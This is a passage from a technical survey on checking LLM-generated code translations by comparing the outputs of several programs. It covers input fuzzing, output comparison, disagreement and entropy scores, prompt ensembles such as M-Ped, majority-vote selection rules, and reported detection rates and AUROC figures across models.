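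More inputs help only if they differ enough. When Valentin and colleagues raised the number of inputs per task from 100 to 10,000 in code generation with GPT-4o, the share of faulty tasks on which they saw any disagreement rose from 68% to 74% on one benchmark and from 66% to 72% on another. Another team, He and colleagues, found no measurable gain between 10 and 1,000 inputs on a sample of 50 tasks.

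A short calculation shows what a given number of inputs can establish. If two programs differ on a share q of the inputs that a fuzzer produces, the probability that N random inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If two translations differ on 1% of inputs, testing 10 inputs misses the difference about 90% of the time, and testing 299 misses it just under 5% of the time. Valentin and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many comparisons are needed for a chosen level of confidence. The calculation covers only the kinds of input that the fuzzer produces. If the fuzzer never produces a negative number, no number of inputs will reveal a division error that appears only with negative numbers.

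The number of outputs compared can be misleading. *ForTress* (2026), a system for translating Fortran to Python, counts every number in an output array as a separate point of comparison. One input that fills an array with a million numbers counts as a million points, even though it tests the program under only one set of conditions.

### Outputs that are hard to compare

Whole numbers and short strings are easy to compare. Decimal numbers are harder because rounding can make the outputs of two correct programs differ in their last digits. An exact comparison would treat those outputs as disagreeing, so most tools allow a small difference. *Kaizen* uses the program's own correctness test if there is one. Otherwise it can add up the absolute differences between two output arrays, take the square root of the sum of the squared differences, or use only the largest difference.

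The limit on the difference between two translations' outputs has to suit how the check measures that difference. If the outputs contain a million numbers and each differs by a billionth, the absolute differences add up to 0.001, but the largest is only a billionth. With a limit of 0.0001, the translations would disagree if the check used the sum and agree if it used the largest difference.

Allowing small differences also makes the groups less clear. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 and three translations return 1.00000, 1.00008 and 1.00016. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree. The number of groups then depends on which translation the developer starts from. The developer can avoid this problem by comparing every translation with the one they plan to use and counting how many agree with it.

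Collections without a fixed order cause a similar difficulty, because two correct programs may print the entries of the same dictionary in a different order. *CodeChemist* sorts the entries by key before comparing them. It also marks numbers and true-or-false values with their type, so that the number 1.23 doesn't match the string "1.23". Numbers can differ by about 0.0001 and still match. Because *CodeChemist* compares programs across languages, it converts Python's `True` and C++'s `true` to one form, which is unnecessary when all the translations are in Java.

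Such conversions can hide real differences between outputs. *CodeChemist* unpacks lists into a plain sequence of values, so `[[1, 2], [3]]` and `[[1], [2, 3]]` would both become `1, 2, 3`. Sorting an ordinary list would be worse, because it would hide the error when a translation returns the right items in the wrong order.

Programs can also stop with an error. If the source program raises an error on an input, a faithful translation normally should too, and two translations that both raise it agree. But if every translation fails on an input that no program should accept, their agreement means little. In He and colleagues' experiments, 20–27% of all runs ended in an error, and on 10–15% of the inputs every program failed. They therefore count an input as a full disagreement of 1 if one program gives a result and the other an error. Two different errors count as 0.8, and two errors of the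 same type count as 0.6 if the programs belong to different groups. They chose these values by hand, and tuning them for each model made almost no difference.

Each run needs a time limit in case the program never finishes. He and colleagues stop each run after 0.2 seconds, which is enough for short exercises but could cut off a correct program that needs longer. *Kaizen* instead bases the limit on the original program's running time, and records a timeout if the translation takes, for example, more than ten times as long.

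Side effects are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a function's return value. *MatchFixAgent* (2025), a tool that checks and repairs translations, includes changes to files, network calls and changes to global state in its definition of equivalent behaviour. Suppose a function writes a report to disk and returns nothing. If the check compares only return values, all five translations agree even if one of them writes an empty file. The developer has to compare the files after each program runs. Each program also needs a fresh copy of the environment, because a file left behind by the first may change what the second does.

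Side effects can also make an exact comparison too strict. On BigCodeBench, a set of more realistic Python tasks, He and colleagues found that valid programs often produced different outputs because the tasks involved side effects, random operations or several acceptable answers, so they grouped the programs by which conditions of the specification they met. A translation usually has less freedom because the source program determines most of these choices, but random numbers and the current time still vary from run to run. Fixing both for the test prevents the false alarms they cause.

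### Turning the groups into a score

Once the programs are in groups, the developer needs a number to act on. Suppose there are K programs, and nᵢ of them are in group i. Three measures are common:

Largest group's share = max nᵢ / K

Pairwise disagreement rate = number of pairs in different groups / (K(K − 1) / 2)

Entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = nᵢ / K

The first is the share of programs that behave in the most common way. The second is the probability that two different programs picked at random disagree. Entropy measures how widely the programs are spread over the groups. It is 0 bits when they are all in one group, and rises as they divide into more groups of similar size.

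In the example, five prompts produce five Java translations of Python's `n // 2`. Three use `n / 2` and two use `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)`. All five return 3 for an input of 7 and 10 for 20. For −7, Java's `/` gives −3, whereas `Math.floorDiv` gives −4, as Python's `//` does. Java's documentation once stated that the two operations differ when the exact result is negative. OpenJDK's *Javadoc of floorDiv() and floorMod() families is inaccurate in some places* corrects this by adding the condition that the quotient must not be a whole number.

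If the developer tests only 7 and 20, there is one group. Its share is 1, and the disagreement rate and entropy are both 0. Adding −7 splits the programs three to two:

- The largest group's share is 3/5 = 0.6.
- Five programs form ten pairs. Each of the three `/` programs disagrees with each of the two `floorDiv` programs, which makes six disagreeing pairs and a rate of 0.6.
- The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits.

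All three measures indicate a problem, so the check correctly flags the translation. The majority answer is wrong because Python gives −4.

The measures don't always rank translations in the same way. With five programs, they give these values for some possible splits:

| Sizes of the groups | Largest share | Disagreement rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
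| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.37 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.32 |

When three of five programs agree, the largest share is the same whether or not the other two agree with each other. The other measures distinguish these cases, and a developer may reasonably treat them differently, because two prompts that independently produce the same alternative are better evidence for it than two unrelated answers. With so few programs, though, all three measures take only a handful of values, so there is little point in finely adjusting the threshold.

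When only one output is right, the disagreement rate gives a lower limit on the number of wrong programs. Every disagreeing pair then contains at least one wrong program, so the disagreement rate on an input is at most twice the share of programs that are wrong on it. Valentin and colleagues prove this for programs that a model generates at random, and the same argument works for a fixed set of translations. In the example, a rate of 0.6 means that at least 30% of the programs are wrong, which is at least two of the five, and three actually are. The rate gives no upper limit on the number of wrong programs, since all five could be wrong in the same way and the rate would be 0.

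Valentin and colleagues calculate the rate a little differently, picking both programs at random from the whole set. They may pick the same program twice, which lowers the expected rate for −7 from 0.6 to 0.48. They also average the rate over all the test inputs, so if −7 is the only one of ten inputs on which the programs' outputs differ, the average falls to about 0.05. Wei and colleagues group programs by their complete list of outputs, so one such input is enough to put the programs in different groups. The entropy then stays at 0.97 bits even if the developer adds more inputs on which all the outputs match.

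When computing entropy, some researchers weight each program by the probability the model assigned to it. In Sharma and David's passenger example, one of the three wrong programs has a weight of 0.9995. The standard formula then gives an entropy below 0.01 bits, which suggests near-certainty, although the three programs all behave differently. Equal weights give 1.58 bits. (The formula printed in their paper leaves out the factor pᵢ in front of the logarithm, which gives a large value in this case.) Sharma and David found that equal weights worked about as well overall. Equal weights are also the natural choice for prompt variants, because probabilities from different prompts are hard to compare.

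### How much disagreement is too much

The scores so far treat two programs that differ on one input in the same way as two that differ on all of them, unless the developer averages over the inputs. He and colleagues take the size of the difference into account. They define the distance between two groups as the average disagreement over all the inputs, and score the program that the user would receive by

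Score = Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ

where the sum runs over the other groups, pᵢ is the share of programs in group i, and dᵢ is that group's distance from the chosen program. On two of their tasks, the ten programs split eight to two. The distance was 0.1 for the task with the digits, where the chosen program was correct, and 1 for a task about pouring water between a glass and a mug, where all ten programs were wrong. Entropy is the same for both tasks, but the scores are 0.02 and 0.8.

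This refinement is sensible for code generation, where a small difference may come from an odd input or a vague description, but it suits translation less well. If the developer plans to use one of the `/` programs and −7 is the only input out of ten that reveals the difference, the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Such a low score would be misleading, because errors on rare inputs are the kind that ordinary tests miss.

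The last step is to choose a threshold. He and colleagues use tasks with known answers to find the threshold that gives the highest accuracy while accepting at most 5% of the wrong programs. On held-out tasks, the check accepted 6.4% of the wrong programs, so a limit that holds on one set of tasks may not hold exactly on another. A developer can choose a threshold the same way, using functions that already have good tests. Without such functions, the simplest rule is to flag every difference on a valid input, which means more translations to review.

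A flag is more useful if it includes the input that caused the disagreement. For the division function, a reviewer who sees that −7 gives −3 in some translations and −4 in others can run the Python function on that value. It's better not to show how many translations gave each result, because here three of the five gave −3, which is wrong, and the counts could mislead the reviewer.

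## Does combining several prompts give better code?

When an agreement check flags a translation, the developer has several versions of the program and needs one that works. A prompt ensemble is meant to provide it by combining the prompts. Researchers either average the model's predictions across prompts while it writes a single program, or have it write a program for each prompt and then choose one. The main experiments on code are on code generation, so their gains may not carry over to translation.

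### Averaging the probabilities

Guo, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *M-Ped*, describe a method that combines the prompts at every token:

1. The developer writes n prompts with the same meaning and attaches the same input to each.
2. The software fills up the shorter prompts with meaningless padding tokens, so that all have the same length, and sends them to the model as one batch.
3. For each prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.
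4. The software averages the n probabilities of each token.
5. It picks one token from the averaged distribution, adds that token to all n sequences, and goes back to step 3 until the program is complete.

Step 4 computes

P(yⱼ) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, X, Pᵢ)

where X is the input, Pᵢ is prompt i, and y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ are the tokens chosen so far. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain why the padding goes on the left. The model predicts whatever follows the end of a sequence, so padding on the right would separate a short prompt from its own answer.

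In the `i // 10` example, the translation depends on the first token after `return`, which is either `i`, leading to `i / 10`, or `Math`, leading to `Math.floorDiv(i, 10)`. Suppose `Math` has a probability of 0.3 under the bare prompt, 0.4 under the role prompt and 0.9 under the strict prompt, and `i` has the rest. The average for `Math` is 0.53, so software that always takes the most likely token would pick `Math`. A majority vote over three finished programs would have picked `i / 10`, because `i` is more likely under two of the three prompts. Averaging lets one very confident prediction outweigh two less confident ones, which helps only if the very confident one is right.

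Guo and colleagues tested M-Ped on HumanEval with two versions of Code Llama, an open model from 2023. The first prompt was the original one, and the second added a line at the top describing what follows as good code. These are averages over ten runs for the smaller model, with the larger model's results from the same settings:

| Model and score | Original prompt | With the added line | M-Ped |
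|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, pass@1 | 32.1% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, pass@10 | 67.2% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| 13 billion parameters, pass@1 | 39.6% | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| 13 billion parameters, pass@10 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 79.8% |

The gains are one to two percentage points. For the smaller model, pass@1 with the original prompt ranged from 28.0% to 39.2% across the ten runs, so a one-point gain in pass@1 could easily be chance. The pass@10 scores vary much less between runs, so the pass@10 gain is probably real. But the prompts differed only in a line of praise above the same task, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts that describe the task differently.

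Averaging two copies of the same prompt would change nothing, since their probabilities are the same, so any gain from M-Ped must come from the differences between the prompts. M-Ped takes roughly twice the computation of a single prompt. Guo and colleagues did not test whether, for code, it would be better to use that extra computation to generate a second program and choose between the two. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and control over how it picks tokens, so they could not test it on the GPT-4 models. Developers who use a commercial model through its ordinary interface usually can't use the method either.

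### Why averaging leaves nothing to compare

M-Ped produces one program, so an agreement check has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the strict prompt had given `Math` a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The average for `Math` would drop to 0.47, and the software would pick `i`. All three sequences would then contain `return i`, and the model would continue from there under every prompt. The finished program would contain `i / 10`, and nothing in it would show that the strict prompt alone would have produced the correct version.

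A developer with access to the probabilities could record how far they differ at each token. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of measurement to average the predictions of different models. Its method, CoRE, gives a token less weight when one model's probability for it is far from the average, and gives a model more weight when it is confident and close to the others. On questions about everyday physical reasoning, correct answers were more consistent across models than wrong ones. None of the paper's six benchmarks tests code, where the signal would probably be noisier because the probabilities from two prompts can differ sharply over whether to call a variable `count` or `total`, which has no effect on what the program does.

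Keeping the programs separate until they are finished avoids this problem. The developer can then run them, flag any disagreement, and still pick one to use.

### Choosing one of several finished programs

Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, introduced a selection rule that later work still builds on. (Despite the title, the task is code generation.) They had Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, write many programs for each task, ran them on a test input, and chose the program that disagreed with the fewest others. The name for such a rule is minimum Bayes risk selection. For each program p it adds up a loss over all the programs q:

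L(p) = Σ ℓ(p, q)

where ℓ is 0 if p and q give the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. The rule returns the program with the smallest total. Since the total just counts the programs that behave differently from p, the winner always comes from the largest group, and the rule amounts to a majority vote over behaviour. A program that crashes counts as different from all the others, so crashes can't win by being common. The rule needs test inputs but no correct outputs.

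On Spider, a benchmark in which the model turns questions into database queries, a single sampled query was correct 48.5% of the time. Choosing among 25 queries, sampled from several prompts with different worked examples, raised this to 63.6%. Shi and colleagues also generated one query from each of 25 prompts without random sampling. These queries were correct 50.8% of the time on average, and choosing among them raised this to 62.1%. Varying the examples was enough to get most of the gain, although choosing other examples changes a prompt more than rewording an instruction does.

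Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, use a softer rule. Instead of asking whether two programs match on every input, they count the inputs on which they match:

S(p) = Σ over other programs q, Σ over inputs x, of [p(x) = q(x)]

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program with the highest score wins. This can give a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose a developer runs five programs on ten inputs:

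- Programs A and B match on all ten.
- Programs C, D and E each have one odd output, on a different input, and otherwise behave the same, so any two of them match on eight.
- A and B each match C, D and E on four.

A majority vote returns A or B, the only programs that match exactly. Under the softer rule, A scores 10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 and C scores 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 = 24, so the rule picks C, D or E. This rule, like a disagreement score averaged over the inputs, suits code generation better than translation, where at most one of C, D and E can be right on all ten inputs. Shi and colleagues tried both kinds of rule on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and found no significant difference.

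Launer and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write 64 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, all from the same prompt. On average, 30.8% of the programs were correct, while the selected program was correct for 41.2% of the problems. The best possible selection rule would have reached 48.9%, the share of problems with at least one correct program. The researchers used the benchmark's own test inputs, which a developer with an untested program doesn't have. *Test-Time Self-Play* (November 2026) uses the method as a baseline.

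Other variants differ mainly in what they compare and how they pick the winner:

- *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups programs whose results match on every input, including the type of any error, and returns the shortest program from the largest group that ran without errors.
- *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) adds up each program's similarity to all the others, counting similar syntax and meaning as well as similar behaviour. The text comparisons bring back the problem that wrong programs can look alike.
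- *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns a program only if the largest group holds a set share of all the programs. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The last of these combines a vote with an agreement check, which makes it the best suited to translation.

### Different prompts, or the same prompt again?

Launer and colleagues got their ten-point gain without changing the prompt. So when an ensemble of reworded prompts beats a single program, the gain may come from the number of programs. Testing whether the rewording helps requires comparing it with repeated sampling from one prompt, using the same number of programs and the same selection rule. At least two groups have done this for code generation, with conflicting results.

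He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, present a tool called DiffCodeGen. It creates test inputs by fuzzing one of the programs, sorts all the programs into two clusters by behaviour, and returns the most central program of the larger cluster. They gave it either 18 programs from repeated sampling or 18 from altered prompts. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the share of problems solved was:

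| Model | One program | 18 from the same prompt | 18 from altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 54.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

Repeated sampling did better than altered prompts for three models, worse for two, and equally well for one. He, Wang and colleagues also ran three of the models three times each on a second version of the benchmark, and repeated sampling did better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 0.9 to 1.6 points depending on the model. On that version, altered prompts averaged 44.7% for GPT-4.1 nano, practically the same as the 44.6% for a single program.

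However, the alterations were crude. Some added a greeting, a joke or a remark about the weather. Others could well make the answer worse, because they shuffled the sentences or added text suggesting that the task had several interpretations. The one called "paraphrase" only put "In other words," in front of the prompt. The experiment is good evidence against adding irrelevant text to a prompt, but weaker evidence against careful rewording.

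In *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024) found the opposite on HumanEval. They generated 20 programs per task, either from one prompt or from many, and selected one with the rule from Shi and colleagues. Multiple prompts raised pass@1 from 43.3% to 48.2% for Code Llama 13B, from 61.6% to 68.9% for Code Llama 70B, and from 68.3% to 73.8% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, pass@1 rose from 81.7% to 82.9%, a difference of two tasks out of 164.

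This experiment favours multiple prompts in two ways. First, GPT-4 wrote the variants, and its instructions included "You may be creative in proposing potential solutions". Some prompts may therefore have contained hints from a model much stronger than the one being tested, which would also explain why GPT-4 itself gained so little. Heineman and colleagues suggest it gained little because stronger models write similar programs under one prompt and under many, but by their measure of overlap GPT-3.5's programs were just as similar as GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5 still gained 5.5 points. Second, the baseline was a prompt picked at random from GPT-4's variants, whereas a developer would more likely repeat a prompt that had already worked well.

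Part of the conflict may come from the difference between finding a correct program and choosing it. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini wrote 100 programs for each MBPP problem. With one unchanged prompt, at least one program was correct for 82.1% of the problems. That share was 82.6% when different roles were added to the prompt, 81.6% with irrelevant text, and 89.9% with different problem-solving instructions. In another experiment, on maths and code, relevant ideas for solving the problem helped more than plain rephrasing.

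These scores assume that someone can recognise the correct program. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report that the benefit of varied prompts can disappear under majority voting. For example, if new instructions produce 5 correct programs out of 100 where there had been none, these scores count the problem as solved, but a majority vote will still return a wrong program if more than 5 wrong ones behave alike.

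An agreement check can use those 5 programs, because they disagree with the wrong ones and trigger a flag. Varied prompts may therefore be more useful in a check than in a vote. They may also raise more false alarms, so repeated sampling and rewording need to be compared separately for checks.

### Which prompts to combine

A useful set of prompts has to produce different answers without producing bad ones. Lau, Hu and colleagues, in *Dipper*, turn this into a formula. GPT-4o writes 200 candidate prompts, and the researchers measure the accuracy uᵢ of each on a small set of solved problems. They also compute an embedding of each prompt, scaled to length 1. For a chosen set of prompts, their score simplifies to

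Score = α Σ uᵢ + log det(RRᵀ)

where the rows of R are the embeddings and α sets how much accuracy counts. The second term measures how different the prompts are. For two prompts whose embeddings have a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 if the embeddings are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become identical, so the logarithm imposes a heavy penalty on near-duplicates. The software builds the set one prompt at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most.

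Lau and colleagues tested Dipper on maths and science questions, not on code. In a preliminary experiment with a small maths model, they took a majority vote over seven answers, each from a different handwritten prompt, and it was correct 57.3% of the time. The same vote was correct 55.8% of the time with no added prompt, and 56.6% on average when all seven answers came from one of the prompts. About half of the gain therefore came from adding a reasoning prompt and half from varying it. With prompts chosen by the formula, Dipper beat repeated sampling at every ensemble size tested. However, the formula counts different wording as diversity even if the model's answers stay the same, which is a weakness for code.

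Heineman and colleagues found that the choice of prompts could decide whether an ensemble helped at all. For Code Llama 13B on HumanEval, they picked 10 of 100 prompts in different ways:

| Prompts | pass@1 with 10 programs | pass@1 with 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 41.6% | 48.8% |
| Ten at random | 39.6% | 47.4% |
| Ten most similar | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Ten most different | 44.5% | 49.2% |

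Only the most varied prompts beat repeated sampling from one prompt, and with 100 programs their lead was less than half a point. Five slight rewordings of "translate this program into Java" are probably closer to the third row than to the last. Prompts that draw attention to different risks, such as number types, rounding or error handling, should provide more useful variety.

A weak prompt can make the ensemble worse than its best member. Suppose three prompts each give a correct translation 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and all wrong translations behave alike. A majority is then correct in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If one of the prompts is correct only 30% of the time, the figure drops to 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 73.6%, which is worse than using either good prompt alone. Real errors are seldom independent, so the gain from combining three good prompts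 is usually smaller than the 9.6 percentage points in this example.

Averaging carries the same risk because a weak prompt affects every token. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written prompt can make M-Ped ineffective. When Zeng and colleagues added a third model to an ensemble with the simplest token-matching method, average scores fell from 61.6 to 59.1, but with CoRE's weighting they rose from 64.6 to 65.5. Some of the fall came from mismatches between the models' vocabularies, which can't happen when all the prompts go to one model.

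### What each added prompt costs

The first few programs bring most of the benefit. With repeated sampling from GPT-4.1 nano, DiffCodeGen solved 47.4% of problems with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. The first three extra programs added about 1.5 percentage points each, and the last ten added 0.06 each. The gains from averaging levelled off even sooner. M-Ped's pass@10 with the smaller Code Llama model was 68.1% with two prompts, 68.2% with three and 67.9% with four, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

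Generation time grows more slowly than the number of programs, because a server can generate many at once. Heineman and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds per task for one program and 38.8 seconds for 100 programs from multiple prompts, including the selection. Methods that ask a model for test inputs also need model calls to generate them. Functional clustering uses one model call per program and one per input, so five programs and ten inputs take 15 calls. Running every program on every input then takes 50 runs, which are quick by comparison.

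Rewording the prompt increases the input a server must process, because a server can process an unchanged prompt once and reuse the result for every generated program. In the DiffCodeGen experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, repeated sampling used 1.1 million input tokens and altered prompts used 6.9 million. The difference could be larger in translation, where each prompt contains the whole source program. Since servers reuse the shared beginning of prompts, a developer can probably avoid much of the extra processing by putting the source program first and the varying instruction after it.

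## How well does disagreement identify wrong code?

If two translations give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, so the number of disagreements is a lower limit on their combined number of errors. Suppose a developer runs two translations of `i // 10`, the faulty `i / 10` and the correct `Math.floorDiv(i, 10)`, on 100 numbers. If 30 of the numbers are negative and not multiples of 10, the outputs differ on those 30.

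### A lower limit on the error rate

Let D be the share of inputs on which two programs differ, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares on which the first and the second program are wrong. If each input has only one right output, D can't be larger than the two error rates added together:

D ≤ e₁ + e₂

Dividing both sides by 2 gives a lower limit on the average error rate:

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ D / 2

If D is 30%, the average error rate is at least 15%. In the example it is exactly 15%, because `Math.floorDiv` is never wrong and `/` is wrong on 30 of the 100 numbers. If both prompts had produced `i / 10`, D and the lower limit would be 0, but the average error rate would be 30%.

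Valentin and colleagues study randomly generated programs that all have the same expected error rate, so D/2 is a lower limit on that rate. Programs from different prompt variants can have different error rates, and then D/2 is a lower limit only on their average. The program the developer plans to use may still be right on every input, as the `Math.floorDiv` version is.

With more than two programs, grouping them by output can give a higher minimum for the share that are wrong. Programs that are right on an input all give the same output, so they are in one group. The share of wrong programs is therefore at least 1 minus the largest group's share. If five programs give five different outputs, at least four are wrong, whereas using half the disagreement rate as the minimum would show only that at least three are.

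### Measuring incoherence

Valentin and colleagues define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two randomly generated programs give different outputs on a random input. They measured incoherence for 16 models on code generation, using HumanEval and 426 problems from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and fuzzing supplied 1,000 inputs. They also measured the true error rate by comparing the programs' outputs with those of a reference solution.

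All ten programs came from the same prompt, so the experiment tests repeated sampling and doesn't show what rewording would add.

A task counted as faulty if any output differed from the reference solution's, and as detected if two programs ever disagreed. Averaged over the 16 models, disagreement detected 69% of the faulty tasks in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The error rate was lower on tasks without any disagreement, at 19% instead of the usual 30% on MBPP and 4.7% instead of 10.5% on HumanEval.

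Some of the remaining MBPP errors may come from the benchmark itself. Valentin and colleagues note that descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions wrong, so ten programs could agree on a reasonable reading and still count as faulty. These flaws matter less in translation.

The averages hide large differences between models, as these results from Valentin and colleagues show:

| Model | Faulty MBPP tasks detected | Faulty HumanEval tasks detected | Error rate, all HumanEval tasks | Error rate, HumanEval tasks without disagreement |
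|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 72% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was a strong sign that a HumanEval program was right, but for Claude 4 Opus it meant very little. Opus's error rate was 6.0% on tasks without disagreement, barely below its 6.3% on all tasks. The two Claude models tended to repeat an answer whether it was right or wrong. Greater ability doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro made only slightly more errors on HumanEval, and disagreement detected a far larger share of them. Newer models have replaced all of these, so developers would have to measure the detection rate again for the model they use.

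Generating more programs helps, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o, the detection rate and the cost of generating the programs changed as follows:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval | Cost for all of MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also increased detection, from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval. A developer who sends each prompt variant once at temperature 0 relies almost entirely on the wording for variation.

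Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models twice, by how many tasks they failed and by how many tasks showed disagreement. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Disagreement could therefore replace tests for comparing models, but these correlations don't show that it can identify individual wrong programs. On HumanEval, the two Claude models had the lowest error rates and the least incoherence, yet disagreement missed about 70% of their faulty tasks.

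### From faulty tasks to faulty programs

Valentin and colleagues state that their method never produces false positives, meaning that it never flags a task if every program the model might write for it is correct, because those programs can't disagree. But a developer wants to know whether one particular program is correct, and a correct program can be flagged because another is wrong. If each program is independently correct 90% of the time and the developer compares a correct program with four more, there is a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance that at least one of the four is wrong and may cause the correct one to be flagged.

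Counting programs instead of tasks also lowers the detection rate. If all ten programs for a faulty task agree, nearly all of them must be wrong, while a detected task usually has both right and wrong programs. Suppose disagreement detects 69 of 100 faulty tasks, and half the programs for those 69 are wrong. A developer who takes one program per task then gets about 35 wrong programs from the detected tasks and 31 from the rest, so the check catches 35 of 66 wrong programs, or 53%.

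Three rates describe how well a check works on the programs that a developer plans to use:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that the check flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged programs that are wrong.

(Papers on code often use "false positive" for a wrong program that the check accepts, which is the opposite of a false alarm.)

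Wei and colleagues measured the first two rates for individual programs. They generated 12 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, computed the entropy of the groups, and chose a program from the largest group. They then set the entropy threshold so that the check would catch 95% or 90% of the wrong choices. In a second version, half of the 12 programs came from another model. Converted into false-alarm rates, their results are:

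| Model | 95% detection, one model | 95% detection, two models | 90% detection, one model | 90% detection, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 28% | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 82% | 51% | 64% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 60% | 40% | 19% | 13% |

With one model, catching 95% of the wrong programs meant flagging well over half of the correct ones. Adding a second model reduced false alarms in every case, probably because different models make different mistakes. Sending several prompts to a single model may not help as much.

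The one-model results also suggest a limit on detection. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the check accepted 18.0% of the correct programs when it detected 95% of the wrong ones, and 36.0% when it detected 90%. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 40.5% and 80.8%. Acceptance almost exactly doubled for both models, probably because all 12 programs agreed on more than 10% of the wrong answers. No threshold can separate one unanimous answer from another, so the check could exceed the limit only by flagging some unanimous answers at random, whether right or wrong. For these two models, even a rule that accepts only unanimous answers would probably detect less than 90% of the wrong programs.

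### Other measures of uncertainty

Checking agreement is a form of uncertainty estimation, in which researchers try to predict from a model's behaviour whether its answer is right. They often compare methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold for flagging programs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

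In an early test of whether disagreement identifies wrong code, Sharma and David had GPT-3.5 write five programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. They compared the entropy of the groups with the share of tests that the top program passed. The correlation was −0.56 for easy problems, −0.52 for medium ones and −0.49 for hard ones, so more disagreement went with fewer passed tests. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer correlated much more weakly with the share of tests passed, at 0.17, 0.11 and 0.09.

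Wei and colleagues found the same contrast in seven newer models. Entropy over groups of programs with the same behaviour correlated with correctness at between −0.60 and −0.74. For entropy computed from token probabilities alone, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to 0.27, so for some models the more uncertain programs were slightly better. Grouping programs by text similarity, embeddings or symbolic execution worked less well than running them. Symbolic execution often ran out of time on complex programs and then treated them as equivalent.

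He and colleagues compared five scores on LiveCodeBench with four models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from the chosen program's behaviour | 0.81–0.84 |
| Average distance over all pairs of programs | 0.79–0.83 |
| Similarity of text, data flow and embeddings | 0.65–0.74 |
| Entropy, with a language model judging which programs are equivalent | 0.61–0.69 |
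| Incoherence | 0.53–0.69 |

He and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their explanation that the higher scores come from measuring how far apart two behaviours are. If all the programs run without errors, incoherence is by definition twice the average distance over all pairs, so on the same inputs the two should rank programs identically. The gap in the table must come from the treatment of crashes, the choice of inputs or how the researchers implemented incoherence. Their appendix also gives an AUROC of 0.824 for GPT-4o mini under the label SE, which appears to be plain entropy over groups formed by running the programs. The best distance score for the same model was 0.844, so running the programs seems to matter more than the formula applied afterwards.

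Disagreement helped identify wrong code in Java and C++ as well as Python. On a benchmark with the same 164 tasks in all three languages, the AUROC of the best score was 0.76 for Python, 0.75 for Java and 0.80 for C++. Disagreement was still useful with fewer programs and inputs. On LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.78 with three programs and three inputs per task, compared with 0.84 with ten of each.

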